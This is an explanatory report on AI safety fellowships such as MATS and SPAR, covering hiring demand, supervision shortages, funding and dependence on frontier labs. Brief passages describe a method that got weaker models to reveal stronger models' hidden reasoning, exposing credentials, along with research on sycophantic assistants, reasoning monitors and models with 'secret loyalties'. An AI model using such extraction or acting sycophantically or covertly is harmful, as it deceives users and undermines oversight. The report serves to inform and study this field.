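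- An iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing line of research and uses each result to choose the next one. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda are examples.
- An amplifier understands the research well enough to contribute, but is most useful managing people and projects or communicating results.

These are rough types, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
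|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | iterators | amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | iterators | machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | amplifiers | iterators |
| Funders of independent research | iterators | connectors |

Few employers wanted connectors. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's idea and needed people to test it. When asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". Yet many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. MATS decided to favour iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place, while trying not to select against amplifiers.

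According to the study, a fellowship is a poor starting point for a complete beginner because learning to do useful research usually takes years, and the main MATS program then lasted only ten weeks. MATS found it more reliable to choose people who were already "90 percent of the way there".

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair because hiring plans don't include people who might found new organisations, and the study deliberately said little about them.

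A reader also objected, quoting an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which considered managers its most important hires. One of the study's authors replied that a single manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators. An employer can therefore value a manager more than any one iterator and still need many more iterators than managers. Some interviewees had said they wanted about 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

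### What had changed by late 2025?

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs the MATS program. The new study covered governance as well as technical work, though with fewer governance interviews. It summarises impressions and doesn't count how many people held each view.

The shortage of senior supervisors had become the main concern. The 2024 study tested the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders and found it only partly true, mostly at mid-sized organisations. By late 2025, Teichman described the shortage of supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organisations generally. The two studies interviewed different groups, which may explain some of the change.

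Employers still wanted iterators for current work, but most of the technical organisations in the later study expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance.

Teichman also distinguished between safety researchers at frontier labs, who test new ideas, and implementation engineers, who build those ideas into a company's models. The engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making a model worse at coding or following instructions. Few people can learn that work outside a lab. It also takes years of software experience, so labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. A fellowship is therefore better preparation for the research jobs. Three months can't replace years of engineering experience, though some interviewees suggested letting fellows practise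 in large shared codebases, which would help a little.

In governance, the biggest gap was experience of government. Many candidates with strong technical skills didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. Employers thought people learned this best by working inside government or on a real policy process, and found such work much more useful than a policy paper written alone. On this evidence, Horizon's placements should prepare people better than mainly research-based fellowships, though its think-tank placements fill less of the gap than its agency placements.

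### Why do employers struggle to hire while graduates struggle to find work?

Both are possible because employers are short of people who need little supervision, and most graduates need a lot. Kidd said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that hiring managers have money and clearly need staff but find few candidates who are good enough. They ask whether each new person is worth the extra management, and whether that person could soon manage others. Kidd had heard of one person on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 direct reports.

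Suppose a research lead has funding for six hires and can spend 10 hours a week supervising them. An experienced researcher needs one hour a week, and a recent graduate needs five. The lead could supervise six experienced researchers but only two graduates. If only graduates apply, four funded jobs stay empty, even if 100 of the applicants would do well with enough help.

More training of the same kind would not fill those jobs. It would add graduates, who already far outnumber new jobs. More managers would help. If each makes room for 5 to 10 people, 20 new managers would let organisations hire 100 to 200 more people if they had the money, a large number for a field that recently added fewer than 300 jobs a year.

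MATS can have a surplus of mentors despite the shortage because mentoring a fellow is a smaller commitment than managing an employee. MATS staff share the supervision, and the mentor has no duty to keep the fellow after the program. MATS may also have rejected some mentors because it doubted the quality of their supervision. The number of researchers willing to mentor therefore doesn't show that their employers can take on more junior staff.

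Both a lack of supervision and internal caps on staff numbers limit hiring. Some larger organisations in Teichman's study had people with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of these caps, so even strong graduates would have had trouble getting jobs there.

### References in place of a licence

A bad hire does more harm when supervisors are scarce, so employers in the late 2025 study trusted direct experience of working with someone more than interviews, degrees or even publications. A strong recommendation from a researcher they knew ranked second. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

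References matter even before the first job. MATS required two for its winter 2026 cohort and SPAR required none, according to the student's account in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). Part-time programs such as SPAR can therefore help people who don't know anyone who could recommend them.

Kidd said MATS gives its fellows credibility but "not formal accreditation". They leave with a mentor's reference, evidence that they passed a selective admissions process, and usually a piece of research. This can work well for a fellow whose mentor is widely known, but it is less useful to an equally good fellow whose mentor is new to the field, because employers can't tell how generous that mentor's references usually are.

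Teichman's interviewees suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS already collects mentors' ratings of fellows, so it could start without much new work. Mentors might give higher scores if they knew employers would read them, but MATS could discourage this by also telling employers each mentor's average score.

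Employers disagreed about how long they needed to judge a candidate. Some thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. The MATS extension suits the first group. A short trial would suit an organisation that mainly wants to know whether someone fits its team, although candidates with jobs would find it hard to take part.

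Publications are a more public credential, but people can dispute their value too. Mikhail's roadmap lists a free AI safety fellowship run by Algoverse, which also charges students for a separate research program. One reader said the paid program cost about $3,000 and offered roughly a 70% chance of publishing at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference. A reader also counted 10 papers co-authored by Algoverse's founder among the 223 at one workshop in 2025.

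The founder replied that tuition pays for mentoring and computing that many students can't get at their universities, and that Algoverse's papers met the same standard as everyone else's. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a paper can meet a workshop's standard and still be weak evidence that someone can do research independently. AI safety has no accrediting body that could rule on such a program, as an established profession would, so applicants and employers have to judge it for themselves.

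### Has AI reduced the number of junior research jobs?

Employers in the late 2025 study expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at frontier labs said that their way of working had completely changed in three years and that they were starting to use AI agents to build whole features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers more often accepted what the model wrote, and someone later had to rewrite it.

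Kidd said that by January 2026 some companies had changed their coding interviews to allow AI assistance. Kidd expected amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two, whereas most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected connectors to become more valuable. Both expected running routine experiments to become less valuable. A newcomer can't easily plan a career around either forecast, and the 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs were also mixed. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but thought the three types still made sense.

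There is no clear evidence that junior research jobs declined during 2026. Anthropic hired dozens of fellows that year, after hiring only a handful from its pilot. But many people who get into full-time fellowships have already published at a leading conference, so demand for them is weak evidence of demand for beginners. ARENA describes the job market as highly competitive, which could reflect a rise in the number of graduates rather than a fall in the number of jobs.

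AI models have become much better at research coding since those interviews, so the decline could come sooner than employers predicted. The best test would be to count how many AI safety jobs are open each year to people who have never held a research post, and to record who gets them.

### Do the programs train too many researchers?

Christopher Clay, who traced the 647 fellows, argued in 2025 that they do. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had found that the most valuable skills to recruit were leadership, policy expertise and media work.

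Clay thought this imbalance affected the whole field. People who might be excellent at advocacy or running an organisation first have to compete as researchers, and many give up. Those who get a research fellowship gain an advantage even for other jobs, because employers treat it as proof of commitment. Someone who isn't quite good enough for one could still be outstanding in government. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question and was only moderately confident in these conclusions.

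A hiring manager disagreed with several steps. The manager wrote that leadership and policy expertise are different from management and communications, and that a good deal of effort already went into training people for policy. The manager would choose a MATS graduate who had become a research manager over someone with a business degree and management experience in technology, because a researcher can learn to manage people adequately on the job, but a manager without technical knowledge can't easily learn to set research priorities. A mathematician had seen the same thing while working in the civil service.

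This is a good reason to hire researchers as research managers. It is a much weaker reason to hire them for operations, advocacy or communications, where few decisions depend on understanding an experiment. The 2024 study found that organisations often hired amplifiers with little experience of AI safety, while Kidd emphasised how hard it is to find people with both management skill and research experience. Both accounts can be true if the easier hires were for general management and the harder ones for research teams.

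Few programs place people in operations, partly because beginners are riskier to host there than in research. One reader pointed out that poor operations work can damage an organisation, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Another had heard that organisations were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff. A program would have to train people before placing them, or find hosts willing to accept that risk.

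The programs have started to respond. MATS added its Founding and Field-Building track, GovAI opened its Applied Track, and ML4Good created a governance version of its bootcamp for people who don't plan to do research. Larkin's list also includes M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, whose experience may also help with the shortage of supervisors. But the larger programs still focus mostly on research, so Clay's main criticism remains largely valid.

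### What are entrants trained to do?

The projects that programs offer are a more direct guide to their training than the programs' names. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each entry with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for AI safety positions mostly without success, treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn.

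The lists show what mentors want to work on, but a count of themes has to allow for differences in program size. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026, while a typical Pivotal cohort has about 18 fellows, so counting each project once would describe SPAR much better than Pivotal. Counting labels instead would give more weight to projects with several labels. One SPAR project, on detecting harmful intentions inside a model before it acts, has three (alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability), so it would count three times as much as a project with one. The lists also don't show how many people joined each project.

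Most technical entrants seem to be learning to run experiments. About three-quarters of MATS's summer 2026 applicants chose its empirical track, and Mikhail estimates that more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work. This training matches the iterator jobs that employers have been trying to fill, but if those employers are right about AI, it also teaches the research skills that will lose value first. Fellows who choose and defend their own experiments should be better prepared than those who only carry out a mentor's plan, because employers expect to need that judgement for longer.

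## How much do the programs and their graduates depend on frontier labs?

The independent programs depend on frontier labs mainly for mentors and access to the most capable models, less for jobs, and hardly at all for direct funding. Lab mentors also influence what fellows study, though mentors from elsewhere do so in much the same way. Fellows in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own programs rely on those companies for mentors, projects and income.

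### Jobs

Anthropic is an important employer of graduates. By autumn 2026 it had hired roughly 44 to 70 of its own fellows in about a year and a half. If the whole field kept growing at its recent rate, it would have added about 350 to 410 jobs in that time, so Anthropic's fellowship may have filled the equivalent of a tenth to a fifth of them. The comparison is rough because the growth rate is based on a count that used guesses for the number of staff at the labs.

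The other programs' graduates seem to depend less on labs, although the data are poor. Clay's estimate of 4.5% leaves out people on the labs' safety teams, and there is no reliable lab share for MATS alumni. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 24 non-academic organisations that have hired alumni. Only four (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI) are large AI developers, but one of these could employ more alumni than ten of the others combined. According to the same page, 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, slightly below the 80% MATS gave earlier.

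Some jobs outside the labs also depend on them. After MATS, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi worked as a contractor for METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and tested GPT-4 before its release. He could do this testing only because OpenAI gave outsiders access to the unreleased model.

Graduates depend moderately on labs for jobs. Those who want to experiment on frontier models depend on them most, and policy graduates, who can work at think tanks, depend on them least.

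### Mentors

In November 2024, MATS listed 34 mentors for its winter 2025 cohort. Thirteen (38%) worked at frontier labs, with seven at Anthropic, six at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI. Another 11 worked at nonprofits and think tanks, seven at universities and two at UK AISI, and one had no stated employer.

The table also shows how many fellows each track had, according to MATS's account of how it chose the mentors.

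| Track | Mentors listed | At a frontier lab | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 10 | 7 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| Agency | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 34 | 13 | 77 |

Lab researchers were most common in the two largest tracks. If every mentor within a track had the same number of fellows, lab mentors would have supervised about 33 of the 77 fellows, or 43%. The true figure could differ by several percentage points, because some mentors take many more fellows than others and MATS accepted a few mentors who weren't on the November list.

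The 2026 figures cover only part of the program. MATS's page for the Anthropic stream lists 11 mentors, compared with seven Anthropic mentors in the whole program two years earlier. But MATS had about 100 mentors in summer 2026, so Anthropic's share may have fallen even as its numbers rose. MATS's newer tracks also use people from outside the labs, and its recent mentors include the chief executive of BlueDot, a protein chemist at Oxford and at least three employees of Coefficient Giving. However, MATS doesn't say how many of the dozens of researchers who pitched projects in the shared summer stream worked at labs.

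Labs also gain mentors when they hire graduates. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and was mentoring at MATS by winter 2025. Arthur Conmy, one of the former fellows Nanda names in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, mentored in the same cohort and worked at Google DeepMind. Labs recruit mentors from nonprofits too. Fabien Roger appeared on the 2024 list as a Redwood Research mentor and now mentors in the Anthropic stream.

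MATS could depend on lab researchers as mentors even if few of its alumni joined labs, because a fellow with a lab mentor may go on to work elsewhere. Joseph Bloom, for example, worked under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and now leads the model transparency team at UK AISI. Suppose that 15 of 100 fellows join labs but 40 had lab mentors. To run without lab researchers, the program would have to find other mentors for those 40.

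Lab researchers also have some say in who becomes a MATS mentor, though the labs don't control the choice. MATS asked 12 advisers to rate the people who applied to be mentors for winter 2025, and later named ten of the advisers. Two of the ten, Nanda and Ethan Perez, worked at frontier labs. They had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS accepted some applicants with middling ratings partly to offset any bias among the advisers.

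The programs probably depend on labs most for mentoring, at least in technical work. If labs stopped their staff from mentoring, MATS could probably fill the places, because 49 of the 87 people who applied to mentor for winter 2025 did not become mentors. But the advisers had rated most of those 49 lower, and fellows would lose references from some of the best-known researchers in the field.

### Models and computing

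People without internal access to a lab must work with models they can download or pay to use, as most of Anthropic's own fellows do. They can examine and change the internal workings of a downloaded (open-weight) model, but with a paid service they see only what the company chooses to show.

The difference between open-weight models and companies' newest models matters for some of the field's main questions. One project in *Google DeepMind*, MATS's page for that lab's stream, tests whether reading a model's step-by-step reasoning reliably catches misbehavior. A fellow can test this on an open-weight model because its full reasoning is visible. Checking whether the result holds for a company's newest model requires access to that model's reasoning, which leading companies now hide from customers.

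In August 2026 the MATS fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer and their colleagues found a way to read the encrypted reasoning that AI companies return to customers. They got weaker models to output the reasoning of stronger models from the same company. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that developers had posted publicly and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords or other credentials in them. They reported the flaw to the companies.

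Outsiders can therefore find serious faults in the labs' products without being granted special access. But they relied on a security flaw that the companies have strong reason to fix, and once it is fixed, outside researchers will again see only what the companies allow.

A mentor at a frontier lab can sometimes help fellows get the resources they need. Dan Valentine, a MATS alumnus who now works at Anthropic, recalled that Perez, their project's mentor, got the fellows access to more models and a large computing budget. Fellows whose mentors lack such connections may have to choose a different experiment.

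Labs donate little of the computing power that the programs use. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $35,000 of credits from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 of access to OpenAI's products in 2026. A technical fellow's computing budget for winter 2027 is up to $16,000 a month, so the OpenAI gift would cover one fellow's maximum budget for less than eight months. MATS could easily pay for what these gifts cover, but some of that money would still go to the labs for their models. The programs therefore depend heavily on labs to supply the strongest models, but very little on their donations of computing power.

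### Money

One funder pays for most of MATS. The table groups Coefficient Giving with Good Ventures, the foundation that has long provided most of Coefficient Giving's money.

| Source of MATS's cash donations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.5 million | $0.45 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $0.29 million |
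| Others | $0.7 million | $0.14 million |
| Total | $6.2 million | $20.9 million |

No frontier lab appears among MATS's cash donors in 2024 or 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied 65% of the cash donations in 2024 and 96% in 2025. Their 2024 share may be understated, because the $1.5 million passed on by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handled MATS's finances before MATS became independent, could include earlier grants from the same funders.

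Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" in *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, while asking for more money to expand. Talos and ARENA have also received large sums from Coefficient Giving.

MATS would have difficulty replacing its grants from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, another funder in the field, directed over $60 million in 2025. Matching those grants that year would have taken a third of that. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's total giving, across all causes, at around $1 billion.

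Donors behind two of the funders were early investors in Anthropic. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as another investor. Both men were already rich from other companies, so these investments don't show that lab shares paid for any particular grant. But a donor who holds shares in a lab has a financial interest in its success, and some graduates go on to work on regulation that could limit that success.

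The programs could become more dependent on frontier labs. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and ended the first day worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. If early investors and employees give some of their gains to AI safety, the programs will have more donors, but their budgets will depend more on Anthropic's share price.

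For now, the independent programs depend very little on labs for direct funding. Their reliance on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, is a greater financial risk. Its employees also mentor at MATS, so an applicant who wants to criticise the funder's priorities could face some of the same difficulties as one who wants to criticise a lab.

### Research questions

Most lab mentors at MATS propose the projects their fellows work on. According to MATS, one mentor in the Google DeepMind stream tells fellows not to expect to pursue their own idea, and another offers about five projects but will consider a fellow's proposal if it fits the mentor's interests. Anthropic lets fellows pitch ideas alongside its researchers.

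Mentors outside the labs often choose their fellows' projects too. Redwood Research, for example, assigns projects by default. A biosecurity mentor in MATS's autumn cohort gave fellows much more freedom, including to propose ideas the mentor hadn't considered. Beginners usually learn research by working on someone else's project, so a lab mentor who chooses the topic isn't necessarily protecting their employer.

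Lab mentors sometimes supervise work that reflects badly on AI companies. In 2023 the MATS fellow Meg Tong worked with Perez and others on a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. All five leading assistants they tested were sycophantic, and the team found that training on human preferences was probably part of the cause.

The labs' influence is easier to see in the overall mix of topics. Most projects in the Google DeepMind stream test ways to monitor models or study why they misbehave. This work is useful whoever builds the models, but it starts from the assumption that someone will. Governance researchers are mainly the ones who study whether a company should train a more powerful model at all, or how governments could stop it. In winter 2025, only eight of MATS's 77 fellows were in the governance track, and none of that track's listed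 mentors worked at a lab.

Most applicants choose experimental work, so labs don't account for all of this imbalance. MATS also supports projects that could restrict the labs. Naci Cankaya, the physicist who moved from SPAR to MATS, works on ways to verify how countries and companies use AI, so that governments could make enforceable agreements to limit it. Another MATS stream is on "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves someone's interests. It partly aims to get frontier companies to adopt sufficient security measures against this.

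Fellows therefore depend on labs for research questions moderately in technical work and little in governance. A better measure would compare the projects of fellows who have lab mentors with those of similar fellows who have other mentors, and count how many in each group could lead to the conclusion that a lab should stop doing something.

### The case for working at a lab

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is one of the most detailed public explanations of why someone worried about AI would join a lab. Carlsmith studied risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years before Anthropic hired him to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He did not come to Anthropic through a training program, but graduates considering a lab job face many of the same questions.

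The simplest argument for working at a frontier lab is that some safety work is impossible or much harder elsewhere. An outsider can suggest how Claude should behave, but Anthropic decides what goes into its training. Carlsmith also wanted to learn how well his ideas about alignment worked in practice, and to work with the people most likely to carry them out.

Carlsmith also argued that a lab can do some useful things better than other organisations can. It can study its newest models and publish the results, set an example of careful testing, or support regulation with the credibility of a company that builds the technology. He thought these benefits probably outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race between AI companies, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

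He did not think the argument depended on Anthropic being good for the world, because a safety researcher could do good at a harmful company if their work reduced the harm more than it helped the company. He gave Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, both important MATS mentors, as examples of people at Anthropic whose work seemed right to him.

One reader replied that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of opposing the company, and that he could have done more good as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator working for a treaty to restrain all the labs. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but didn't want to rely on it entirely. He thought a pause in AI development would help little if nobody used the time to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside labs could promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

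Carlsmith acknowledged a weakness in that last point. He was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a large cost to its business. It is harder for a company to share evidence of danger when doing so delays a product than when it improves the company's reputation.

### The case against

The most basic objection is that safety researchers help companies build the technology that creates the risk. Carlsmith put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic could play an important part in causing that. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to try to build superintelligence with current knowledge. The reader who wanted Carlsmith to work for a treaty thought the post read like a full justification for *not* joining Anthropic.

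A safety researcher who joins a company can also make it look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic, including that he is more worried about misaligned AI. Most graduates who take lab jobs don't publish a long account of their doubts, so the public sees only that they joined.

Employees may also become less willing to criticise the company. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval to write about his work there. He could write freely about other subjects as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure. A graduate with no public reputation would probably find it harder to negotiate similar terms, and would have more to lose by testing them.

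Employees who hold shares in their lab have another conflict of interest. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter thought it especially important for Carlsmith to avoid holding shares, because he might later need to be visibly impartial. Another commenter suggested that a warning could be more convincing if it went against the speaker's financial interests. Both can be true, but the second point applies only if employees speak out, and shares give them a financial reason not to.

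Carlsmith could not fully answer the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. If most safety researchers work for one company, they may come to share its assumptions, and other organisations lose people they need. He thought his job there suited him unusually well and accepted that he was adding to the problem. That defence is reasonable for someone with rare skills, but weaker for a graduate who would do similar experiments at Redwood Research or UK AISI.

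The evidence that graduates drift from safety into capabilities work is weak. Neither MATS's reports of alumni working on pretraining nor Clay's estimate shows that these people moved there from safety jobs. Carlsmith thought parts of the AI safety community had been too strict about safety work that also makes models more capable, since a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more capable. The strongest objection to his view is that safety researchers in a company face constant pressure to choose projects that also help its products. Only job histories covering several years could show how often graduates move from safety to capabilities work.

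For most graduates, whether to join a lab probably depends on what they would do otherwise. If the lab could easily hire someone equally good, the graduate's choice makes little difference to the lab or its safety work. A small nonprofit or a government institute may find it much harder to replace the same person. The case for joining a lab is therefore strongest when the work needs internal access and few others could do it, and weakest for a general research job that also exists elsewhere.

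### Researchers who left labs in 2026

In 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, both to join METR, an outside evaluator. Engels was a MATS fellow under Nanda. Benton's known connection with MATS is as a mentor, and its Anthropic stream page still lists him. Two moves are weak evidence of how often researchers leave labs, but they show that an outside evaluator can recruit people with lab experience. A few years at a lab could be useful preparation for a graduate who wants to test frontier models independently.

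Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety concerns. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. It isn't clear whether Coxon had been through a training program. The resignation made headlines around the world, which complicates the argument that labs deprive the field of critics, because someone who has worked at a lab and left may get more attention than someone who never joined. But that attention helps only if lab employees are willing to leave and free to explain why.

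In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

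MATS listed Korbak as a mentor in 2025, but it isn't clear whether any of the three had been a fellow in a program. If the researchers are right, safety staff at OpenAI can lose their jobs over contact with an outside evaluator, even when they consider that contact part of their work. On OpenAI's account, the case is mainly about confidentiality. Either way, a graduate considering a lab job has reason to ask what staff may tell outside evaluators and who decides.

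Anthropic has also lost support among former allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers Adler knew considered it the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to show that a lab could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that its rivals would compete on safety too. Adler's remark is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, and Anthropic still easily attracts applicants to its fellowship.

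The split could still affect graduates' careers. Employers in the field rely on personal recommendations, so a job at Anthropic might count against someone who later applies to an organisation campaigning to stop the labs. Graduates who join Anthropic also have less chance of shaping it than its early employees did, most of whom came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and the fellows it has hired make up at most about 1.4% of them.
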